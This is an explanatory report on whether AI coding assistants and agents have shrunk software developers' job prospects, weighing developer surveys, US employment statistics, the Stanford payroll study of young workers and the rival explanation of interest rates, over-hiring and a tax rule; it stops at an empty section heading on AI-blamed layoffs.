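# AI coding tools and developers' jobs: the state of the job market and who bears the cost

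## What developers fear and how a slack job market is measured

Since about 2021, many software developers have worked with AI tools that write code. Coding assistants suggest code or answer questions while a person writes the program. Coding agents carry out whole programming tasks, running and correcting their own code, while a person directs or checks them. Over the same years, developers' jobs became harder to find. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, contrasts the easy job offers of the years before 2020 with LinkedIn profiles that now advertise for work "for months on end". Developers, employers and economists disagree about how much of that change the tools caused.

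### What developers say

In its 2025 annual survey, which more than 49,000 people took, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" According to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 64% answered no. The other 36% answered yes or were not sure. A year earlier, 68% answered no.

A newer survey, Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), ran from July to September and drew 5,463 developers. It asked how likely they thought it was that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely", 50% chose one of the two "unlikely" answers, and the rest put it at even odds. The question did not mention AI, so some of that 26% may have had a recession or their health in mind. Recent layoffs may also have influenced the answers,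 since nearly one respondent in ten had been laid off in the previous nine months.

Worry about AI itself is clearer among web developers. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that job loss was the top general AI risk among respondents to the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey. Greif, who publishes the survey, also relays one respondent's remark that a developer can lose a job to AI that cannot do it if the boss believes it can. The survey had 7,258 respondents, but beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) reproduces its warning that a questionnaire about AI tends to attract people who already use AI and care about it.

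Developers worry about more than losing their jobs. Adaptavist, a software consultancy, surveyed 1,000 developers in Britain, the United States, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Woollacott's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (2026) reports that nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already holding back their own progress. They complained of fewer chances to learn by doing and of the time they spend checking what the tools produce. Some of the developers interviewed for 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* felt they were losing their skills. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by JetBrains, which makes programming software, reports similar fears, centred on code quality, professional competence and losing control of the work.

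Other survey results are more positive. The job board DevITJobs collected 15,729 responses across Europe, and 82% of respondents still thought learning to code was worthwhile, although junior developers were feeling squeezed (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*). In 2025, four in ten developers said AI had already widened their career opportunities, according to the World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026). The workforce may be evenly split. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), based on a survey of tech workers in general, describes one half that feels more capable than ever and another half that doubts its own value.

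These percentages are imprecise. Survey respondents are volunteers, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own site, blog and email list. JetBrains adjusts its results for geography, employment and other factors, which helps, but developers who have given up and left the profession are unlikely to answer any developer survey. The results suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of developers think their job or career is at risk. Employment records are needed to tell whether they are right.

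### The tools and their dates

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, previewed its Copilot coding assistant in 2021. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) lists a survey about Copilot, conducted in February and March 2022, with 2,047 respondents. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. GitHub began selling Copilot to whole companies around January 2023, and Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, in February 2025. During 2026, agents began to finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

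Adoption lagged behind the launches. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). The 2026 figure is not directly comparable because the company reworded the question and changed how it identifies professionals. Agents spread faster. Claude Code submitted no code changes to GitHub in March 2025 and 135,000 a day in February 2026, about 4% of all changes on the site (Hazaël-Massieux, *Web Standards and AI-driven development*, 2026). JetBrains (2026) estimates that by the summer of 2026 only about 23% of developers still wrote most of their code by hand.

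The dates matter because a tool cannot have caused a fall in hiring that began before anyone used it. The phrase "since AI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean since ChatGPT, a chatbot into which developers pasted questions, or since Claude Code, which does the task itself.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years, researchers usually compare occupations by their AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already doing. One way to build the score is to list the occupation's tasks and judge which of them a model could handle; if it could handle six out of ten, the exposure is 0.6. Another is to look at what people use the models for. Giray and colleagues cite an analysis of four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which software development was the leading use. Developers score near the top by either method, but the score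 doesn't show whether AI will help or hurt them. A developer who hands six tasks out of ten to an agent might produce far more software, or the employer might need fewer developers. Exposure also varies within the job. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of AI users generated code in areas they knew well, and only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

### Two counts of American developers

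Two official surveys put the number of software developers in the United States at about 2.5 million (February 2026) and about 1.69 million (May 2025). The nine months between them account for almost none of the gap.

The larger number comes from a monthly survey in which Census Bureau interviewers contact roughly 60,000 households and ask what work each adult does. It includes the self-employed and relies on people's own descriptions of their jobs. The smaller number comes from a survey in which employers report their staff by occupation to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It leaves out the self-employed and relies on employers to decide who counts as a developer, so a woman who tells an interviewer that she is a software engineer may appear in her company's return as a systems analyst or a manager.

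Such differences in labelling probably account for most of the gap, since self-employment has been fairly rare among American developers. It may be growing. In Stack Overflow (2026), 10.5% of respondents worldwide worked in a one-person business, up from 3.9% a year before. According to the company's blog, the share who call themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed barely changed, so the jump may partly reflect how people read the question. If the increase is real, developers who leave a payroll to work alone will drop out of the employer count but remain in the household count.

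Each survey also has a weakness in tracking change over time. A sample of 60,000 households contains perhaps 800 developers, so the estimate for any single month has a margin of error of about 7% either way, or some 175,000 people. A smaller monthly rise or fall may be noise. The employer figure is much steadier, partly because the bureau pools three years of returns to make it, but the pooling also makes it slow to show a turn in the market.

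Neither figure covers everyone who writes code, because official statistics count computer programmers, web developers and software testers separately. "Computer programmers" is now a small category that was shrinking long before AI tools went on sale, so a headline about collapsing programmer employment may have little to do with the 1.69 million or the 2.5 million.

### Employment, unemployment, openings and hires

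A job market is slack when more people want work than employers want to hire. Four measures help gauge slack, and they can move in different directions.

Employment is the number of people who have a job. People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number of employed and unemployed people combined. The rate for a single occupation has two limitations. A developer who takes a warehouse job counts as an employed warehouse worker. Statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a computer science graduate who has never had a job does not count as an unemployed developer.

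Openings are jobs that employers are trying to fill at a given moment. The US government counts them by industry, not by occupation, so studies of developers rely on online job advertisements. The counts are usually reported as a posting index, which sets the number of advertisements on a base date at 100; an index of 70 means 30% fewer than on that date. An index that starts at the height of a boom makes an ordinary year look like a slump. Advertisements also don't match openings exactly, because one advertisement can cover several jobs and some employers leave advertisements up with no intention of hiring.

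Hires, the number of people who start with an employer during a month, can fall by half while employment stays flat. Suppose companies employ 100,000 developers, and each month 3,000 leave and 3,000 join. Then developers become nervous and resign less often, so only 1,500 leave each month, and companies replace each of them. Employment is still 100,000, but outsiders have half as many chances of getting hired.

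The vacancy ratio is the number of job openings divided by the number of unemployed people. In an invented region with 1,000 developers in work, 40 looking for work and 20 openings, the ratio is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. US statistics often use the inverse, which here is two unemployed people per opening. If openings drop to 10 and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 0.25, or four unemployed people per opening. The unemployment rate stays at 3.8%, so anyone who watched only that rate would miss the change.

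An average ratio can also hide two different markets. Suppose, in the example above, that 18 of the 20 openings ask for more than three years' experience and 24 of the 40 people looking are juniors. The 16 experienced developers then have 18 openings, more than one each, while the 24 juniors have two, or twelve people per opening. An experienced developer and a new graduate in that region could give conflicting accounts of the market that are both accurate.

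### Fewer juniors in a larger workforce

The same arithmetic applies to employment. Junior developers make up roughly 8% of the workforce, so even a steep fall in their number moves the total very little. In this invented case juniors lose a fifth of their jobs while everyone else grows by a modest 3%:

| | Before | Change | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior developers | 80 | −20% | 64 |
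| All other developers | 920 | +3% | 948 |
| All developers | 1,000 | +1.2% | 1,012 |

The change in total jobs is the weighted sum of the changes in junior jobs and all other jobs: 0.08 × (−20%) + 0.92 × 3%, or about 1.2%. If every junior job disappeared, 8.7% growth in the other jobs would keep the total from falling.

The total number of developers is a poor guide to how people at the start of their careers are doing. In a blog post, *The data does not show mass unemployment*, the computer scientist Lemire (2026) notes that the United States had more developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to $148,000. That is good evidence against a general collapse, but there could still have been a sharp fall among juniors, which would not show that the occupation as a whole is shrinking.

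The number of junior developers can also fall without any dismissals. Studies that use payroll records define juniors as workers aged 22 to 25, and about a quarter of that group turns 26 each year. In the example, 20 of the 80 juniors would move into the older group, so employers would need to hire 20 new ones to keep the number level. If they hired only 10, the junior count would fall by an eighth in one year. Studies of job postings instead define juniors by required experience, with a limit of three years. A forty-year-old nurse who retrains as a developer would count as a junior only under the second definition.

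### Where the views part

People disagree about whether developer jobs are scarcer partly because they look at different measures, and employment, hires and postings can move in different directions. Those who accept that jobs are scarcer disagree about the cause. Some blame AI tools, while others blame higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

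Forecasts differ even more widely. Some forecasters expect the profession to grow, building more software because software has become cheap, while others expect it to need far fewer people. Meanwhile, the Linux Foundation (2026), which sells technical training, reports that organisations are understaffed in AI and other strategic fields.

The last disagreement is about who should pay for job losses, and it depends only partly on the others. A developer who loses a job because interest rates rose has the same rent to pay as one who loses it to a coding agent, but it is harder to argue that the companies selling the agents owe the first developer anything.

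## The view that AI tools are closing entry-level jobs

People who hold this view argue that companies used to give new graduates small, well-specified tasks, and that a coding agent can now do many of them while an experienced developer checks the results. They believe companies are therefore keeping their current developers and hiring fewer beginners, so the total number of developers barely changes and the loss falls on people who never get a first job.

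People who hold this view most often cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which was first published in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. Miners once took canaries underground because gas overcame the birds before people, and the title suggests that young workers may be an early sign of changes that will reach others later.

### What the payroll records contain

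ADP runs the payroll for American employers that together have more than 26 million workers. Its monthly records give each worker's age, pay and usually job title, so they are available sooner than most official statistics and are more detailed than a household survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a firm that changed payroll provider would otherwise seem to have dismissed all its workers. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

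ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to official occupation codes. About 30% of the records had no title, and the researchers filled many of the gaps with the title the same worker held earlier or later. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 12% with the gaps filled and 8% without.

The exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 and human raters to judge the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. The Stanford researchers ranked occupations by score and divided them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, which has 38% of the workers in the sample. Cleaners and plumbers are in the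 least exposed group, which has 6%.

The study then compared age groups. If falling sales or a bad year in the industry explained the job losses, 45-year-olds in the same occupations should have lost jobs too. This check is imperfect, because any hiring freeze, whatever its cause, hurts people without a job more than people who already have one.

### The 19% gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

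The 19% figure is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed occupations and what it would have been with 10% growth, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The monthly version of the data, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, had 4.6 million workers in its sample in November 2022, of whom 7.4% were aged 22 to 25. If 57% of those were in exposed occupations, as in the paper, that is about 194,000 people. An 11% fall removes about 21,000 jobs, and 10% growth would have added 19,000, so about half of the gap is growth that did not happen. Because the less exposed occupations grew, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

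Experienced workers did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations rose by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, against 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, using the same calculation. Earlier versions of the paper reported headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for events at each firm, so reading 13%, 16% and 19% as one series exaggerates the trend.

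Richardson (2026), ADP's chief economist, reports that in July 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year before, the 34th consecutive month of decline. In the least exposed jobs it was flat. The decline in June was 4.3%, according to ADP Research, so it may be slowing, though one month is too little to tell.

The shortfall came from reduced hiring. After 2022, the rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left their employers fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. That rate should have risen if companies had been dismissing young people to replace them with AI. The rate at which companies hired young workers fell further in exposed occupations. Because young workers keep ageing out of the group, a drop in hiring shrinks it quickly.

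### Young software developers

The estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations remains about 19 percentage points when all computer occupations are removed. A slump confined to the technology industry therefore cannot explain the result. But the gap describes young office workers in general, so claims about developers require separate figures.

A separate series covers developers. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% below its late-2022 level, based on data to September 2025. On the dashboard, which opened in 2026, that number has fallen by more than 20% since November 2022, while the number of developers aged 41 to 49 has risen by more than 20%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the declines for developers in the next-youngest groups as modest.

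Some of the decline among developers in their late twenties may be due to companies hiring fewer of them when they were younger. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by the autumn of 2026. If companies hired fewer 24-year-olds in 2023, they will have fewer 27-year-olds now, even if they treat 27-year-olds the same as before.

The developer series is weaker evidence about AI than the 19% gap because it doesn't include a comparison group less exposed to AI. It shows that young developers did much worse than older ones, but that could be because of AI or because the technology industry stopped recruiting graduates for other reasons.

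After ChatGPT's release, the base pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of their older colleagues, although the difference has since narrowed. This is puzzling, because beginners' pay might be expected to fall behind if companies wanted fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring the lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remain. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at many software companies.

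### Why beginners would lose out first

The researchers propose an explanation based on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught in a course, like the database queries and sorting functions covered in a computer science degree. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, from mentors and from having seen a similar problem before. It includes things a degree doesn't cover, such as why the company split its payments system in two, or which of five urgent bugs can wait until Monday.

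Language models learn from text, so they should be better at codified knowledge, which is written down, than at tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Experienced developers have both, and the tools may make their tacit knowledge more valuable, since somebody has to decide what to build and notice when the code is wrong. On this view, companies get more from their senior staff and have less reason to hire beginners.

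To test the idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and score each from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and for tacit knowledge. For young workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations with a high codified score. For older workers, it grew faster in occupations with a high tacit score. This pattern fits the idea, but the test is rough. The instructions to the model listed programming as an example of codified knowledge, so developers were likely to score high on that scale. The codified result also stops being statistically significant once the researchers control for how many graduates each occupation employs, though the tacit result for older workers remains significant.

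Data on how people use AI support this view somewhat better. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude models into automation, where the user hands over the task, and collaboration, where the user works on it with the model or learns from it. The researchers cite software as an occupation where automation is common. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation score was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from chance at older ages. Collaborative use was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

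The decline among exposed young workers was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed occupations. Those states probably have more software companies too, so the steeper decline could reflect conditions in the technology industry as much as the use of AI.

Experience protects developers only as long as the tools can't do what experienced people do, and it may become clear over time whether that protection lasts. If tacit knowledge is a lasting advantage, the harm should stay with beginners, but if the tools are taking over tasks starting with the easiest, older developers should be affected next.

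### Résumés, job advertisements and Census records

Payroll records don't show which employers use AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used job advertisements to identify them, in a study of American résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. They then compared junior staff at adopters with junior staff at other firms using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one.

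According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), junior employment fell sharply at AI adopters, meaning firms that advertise for AI specialists, relative to other firms, while senior employment followed much the same path at both. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Within an occupation, employers also dropped the tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for juniors. A company that was only short of money would advertise fewer junior jobs but would have no particular reason to rewrite the advertisements. However, adopters differ from other firms in many ways, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of AI. The firm-level causal studies address that question.

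Tucker (2026), a working paper for the US Census Bureau, used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official counts of hires and jobs built largely from employers' unemployment insurance records. They cover nearly all private employers, which avoids the objection that ADP's customers may be unusual. Tucker compared state-industry pairs, such as finance in Ohio, by the industry's exposure to AI. Early-career hiring fell in the exposed pairs immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although after adjustment some of the decline may have begun earlier. Like the Stanford team, Tucker found that sensitivity to interest rates explained little of the decline.

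The Census records don't include occupations, so a young developer and a young cashier at the same bank look the same in the data. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which also slightly weakens the case that AI tools caused the fall. Few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, and coding agents were more than two years away. Employers may have paused hiring in anticipation, or something else may have changed at the same time.

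### Where senior developers will come from

Today's senior developers learned by doing junior work, such as fixing small bugs, and by having someone more experienced explain their mistakes. People who hold this view worry that if companies stop hiring beginners, too few developers will be able to supervise the tools in fifteen years.

No single company has much reason to train beginners, because training costs money and a trained beginner can leave for a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued that trainees pay for general training themselves, by accepting low wages while they do useful routine work. If an AI tool does that work more cheaply, trainees can no longer cover the cost of their training this way, and the arrangement may break down even though every company would like more trained people. Luis Garicano, an economist whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, calls this "the AI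 Becker problem".

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six senior engineers in South Korea in March 2026. South Korea is an early case because its workers took up generative AI unusually fast and its large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting graduates in yearly cohorts. Yu and Moon cite a count in which advertisements for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of the remaining advertisements were for entry-level jobs.

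Yu and Moon found that senior engineers now use AI tools to do work that once went to beginners. Beginners lose what the researchers call "productive struggle", the slow and often unsuccessful effort through which people learn to recognise a problem. Heavy use of AI has also become normal in university courses, which makes it hard for any one student to hold back. Beginners and senior engineers see the situation so differently that neither group is well placed to correct it.

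The researchers recruited the fourteen participants through their own contacts, so the study can show how such a change might happen but not how common it is. None of the juniors had started work yet, so nobody will be able to observe for years whether they become worse engineers than their predecessors.

A shortage of experienced developers would probably develop slowly. In the invented region of 1,000 developers, 20 juniors a year join the experienced group. If the number of juniors falls by a fifth, only 16 do. After ten years the region would be short of about 40 experienced developers, or 4% of its workforce. Employers could fill part of that gap by raising pay or by hiring people who start at 28 instead of 23, and they may not need to fill it if the tools improve enough. The shortage would become serious if junior hiring kept falling for a decade and software still needed as many experienced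 people as it does now.

### The authors' cautions

In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford researchers say they "cannot yet answer" definitively whether AI is causing these changes.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts that gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. In a sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. The researchers treat the unadjusted and adjusted estimates as the ends of a range. The adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces exactly the knowledge that degrees teach,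 but it correctly removes the pandemic's effect if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling.

Most developers have degrees. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment among young workers fell generally, with little difference by exposure to AI. The difference by exposure was clearer in occupations with few graduates, such as clerical work.

Some of the trends are also older than ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed, and peaked in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the other 17 are the ones that need explaining. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the broadest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically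 significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones probably had causes other than AI.

National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where many developers work, the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of the remaining difference. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a gap of about 13 points in the monthly household survey after subtracting the equivalent gap for older workers, but the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed in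 that survey.

Estimates that control for each firm's circumstances have become less stable. They compare more and less exposed young workers at the same company in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze cancels out. In August 2025 the estimated relative fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes software developers, was about 11%. With the same rules for choosing firms, the revised data give about 5%, which could be chance. Looser rules give nearly 7%, which probably isn't. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimate has stayed at 10% or more.

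## The view that interest rates and over-hiring caused the slump

Many economists accept that young developers are struggling to find work but doubt that AI is the main reason. Employers began advertising fewer jobs in the spring of 2022, soon after borrowing started to get more expensive and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. These economists think companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. That hurt beginners most, because they did not already have jobs.

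### Advertisements fell before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make this case in *Looking for the Ladder*, in response to the Stanford payroll study. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI coding tools and has an interest in the answer. But their evidence comes from a commercial database that many other researchers use, so others can check it.

The database belongs to Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites and removes duplicates. Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million American advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, covering 767 occupations. They used the same exposure scores as the Stanford researchers and also sorted occupations into five groups, so the two teams do not disagree about which jobs count as exposed.

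Job advertisements for the most exposed group peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Employment of young workers in the payroll data started to fall only around November, when ChatGPT appeared, but Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this is a delayed effect of the earlier hiring freeze, since a company that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

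They also doubt that companies could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. For AI to explain that, companies would have had to decide within about six months of ChatGPT's release that a chatbot could replace junior staff, and then reorganise their work around it. OpenAI let other companies build on ChatGPT's model only from March 2023, and started selling a corporate version with security guarantees that August. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

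The survey is weaker evidence for developers than for most workers, because developers can start using a coding assistant without waiting for a company plan. But GitHub's Copilot went on general sale only in June 2022, after job advertisements had begun to fall. At that time it mostly completed lines and short functions. So the timing argument holds for the start of the slump, but it doesn't explain why hiring was still low three or four years later.

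### Junior and senior advertisements

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel, and junior advertisements levelled off sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones. This comparison is probably their best evidence, because it is made within the same occupations and doesn't depend on when any tool came out.

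The Lightcast data also has limits, because Lightcast infers how senior a job is from its title and description. In a slack job market, an employer can advertise a junior job and hire somebody with five years' experience, so beginners can lose out even if the number of junior advertisements stays the same.

Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the larger loss among young workers to ageing. If employers hired no one for a year, the 22-to-25 group would shrink by about a quarter, while every older group would stay the same size because people would move up into it from the group below. Young people's employment would fall sharply in payroll records even though employers had treated all ages alike.

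Ageing alone can't produce the Stanford result, though, because young workers in less exposed occupations get older at the same speed. Hiring must also have slowed more in the exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute that difference to interest rates.

### Dearer capital

Paying developers is a kind of investment, because a company pays their salaries now for software that earns money later. Suppose a project costs $1 million in salaries this year and will bring in $1.25 million five years from now. If the company could earn 1% a year on its money elsewhere, that future income is worth about $1.19 million today, and the project is worth doing. At 6%, it is worth about $930,000, and the project is no longer worth doing. Start-ups are especially vulnerable to high rates, since most of their income lies years ahead and their investors can get a safe return elsewhere. The Federal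 Reserve raised its main rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the summer of 2023.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the occupations most exposed to AI happen to be in the industries most sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed group work in information, finance, or professional and technical services, against fewer than 2% in the least exposed group. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. These occupations can therefore do badly in a downturn even without AI, but the 2020 fall is not evidence about interest rates in particular, because the Federal Reserve was cutting them at the time.

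Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude that the most plausible cause of young workers' troubles is "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades". Beginners usually suffer most in a slowdown, and LinkedIn figures from July 2025 fit that pattern, with entry-level hiring 23% below its pre-pandemic level and all hiring 18% below. They do not rule out that AI will reduce junior jobs later.

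### Over-hiring and remote work

During the pandemic, people did more of their shopping, work and entertainment online, and many software companies hired as if that growth would continue. When it slowed, they had more developers than they needed. The cheapest way to correct this is to stop hiring and wait for people to leave, which can take years. A company that has 200 developers, needs 160 and loses 10% of its staff a year will take a little over two years. If only 5% leave each year, which is more likely when people are nervous about resigning, it will take more than four. Over-hiring in 2021 could therefore still have held back recruitment in 2025. But this explanation becomes weaker every year, and companies that made large layoffs should have finished correcting sooner.

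Remote work could explain why beginners did worse than everyone else. Software development is among the easiest jobs to do from home, but a new developer learns by asking the person at the next desk and watching how others work, and both are harder from home. If beginners take more effort to train, employers will prefer people who need less training. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a paper by Lambert and Schindler suggesting that hiring in remote-friendly occupations shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic.

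Brynjolfsson disputes this explanation. He isolated the effect of remote work and still found the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers, according to *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The gap also persists when technology companies are excluded, so their over-hiring can't be the only cause. Remote work is still hard to rule out completely, because AI can partly do many of the jobs that people can do from home.

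### The tax rule and offshoring

An American tax change also made developers more expensive from 2022. Until then, a company could deduct the whole cost of developing software from its taxable profit in the year it spent the money. For tax years beginning after 31 December 2021, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 required companies to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen years for work done abroad.

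The effect on a small company could be severe. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent it all on American developers' salaries, leaving no profit. Because the rule counted the first year as half a year, the company could deduct only a tenth of the salaries, or $100,000. At the federal rate of 21%, it owed $189,000 in tax on the other $900,000, money it didn't have. The company would recover the deductions later, so the rule did the most damage to young, growing companies with little cash. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, starting with the 2025 tax year, and let small businesses claim it for earlier years. Companies must still spread deductions for work done abroad over fifteen years.

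The dates fit fairly well. The rule took effect about three months before job advertisements peaked, although many companies expected Congress to cancel it before they had to pay. The job site Indeed's index of software job advertisements reached its low in May 2025 and has risen since, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). But Congress didn't act until two months after that low, so something else probably started the recovery. The rule also can't explain why beginners did worse than seniors, whose larger salaries produced larger tax bills. Nor can it explain events outside the United States, and SIEPR cites research that found similar falls in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in Britain.

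Offshoring would reduce the number of developer jobs in America but not worldwide. Companies that learned during the pandemic to manage developers working from home could also manage developers in Bangalore or Kraków, who cost less. Higher borrowing costs gave them a reason to try. The tax rule discouraged this, because it treated foreign work much less generously than American work.

The Australian software company Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs in March 2026, including about 640 in North America, 480 in Australia and 250 in India, according to Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026). If offshoring were the main cause of layoffs, the cuts should spare cheaper countries, and at this company they did not. These figures don't show what happened to new hiring, where offshoring would be harder to see.

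### The Stanford reply

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which answered the interest-rate argument. They compared occupations' AI exposure scores with estimates, from a 2020 paper by Zens and colleagues, of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average. Building workers' jobs, for example, depend heavily on borrowing and have little exposure to AI.

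They then split occupations into two halves by sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, young people's employment fell further in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the average occupation. Tucker's study of Census records is consistent with this finding.

Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same 2020 paper to support their argument, because it found that rate rises do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. The two readings are probably compatible. Before language models, the tasks that economists called easy to automate were mostly routine ones in offices and factories, and a job can be routine without being exposed to AI.

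The Stanford researchers acknowledge that the interest-rate estimates in their test use broader occupational categories than the exposure scores and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. The estimates also predate the pandemic, so they can't reflect how far software hiring had come to depend on low interest rates by 2021. The test is good evidence against interest rates as a general explanation for office workers, but weaker evidence for software.

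The Stanford researchers conceded that their comparison within firms showed a notable fall in employment only from 2024, not from late 2022. They also wrote that the steep fall among young software developers had various causes.

Iscenko and Curto Millet therefore seem to be right about 2022 and 2023. The later period is harder for them to explain. The Federal Reserve stopped raising rates in July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024, yet the gap within firms kept growing and reached about 16% by October 2025. Hiring may respond slowly to lower rates, but a gap that opens after rates have peaked and widens as they fall needs another cause. The August 2026 revision has since made that gap smaller and less certain. SIEPR's economists similarly conclude that causes other than AI plausibly explain the drop around 2022, and that AI becomes a more plausible cause from 2024, when the models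 were better and more companies used them.

### Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI

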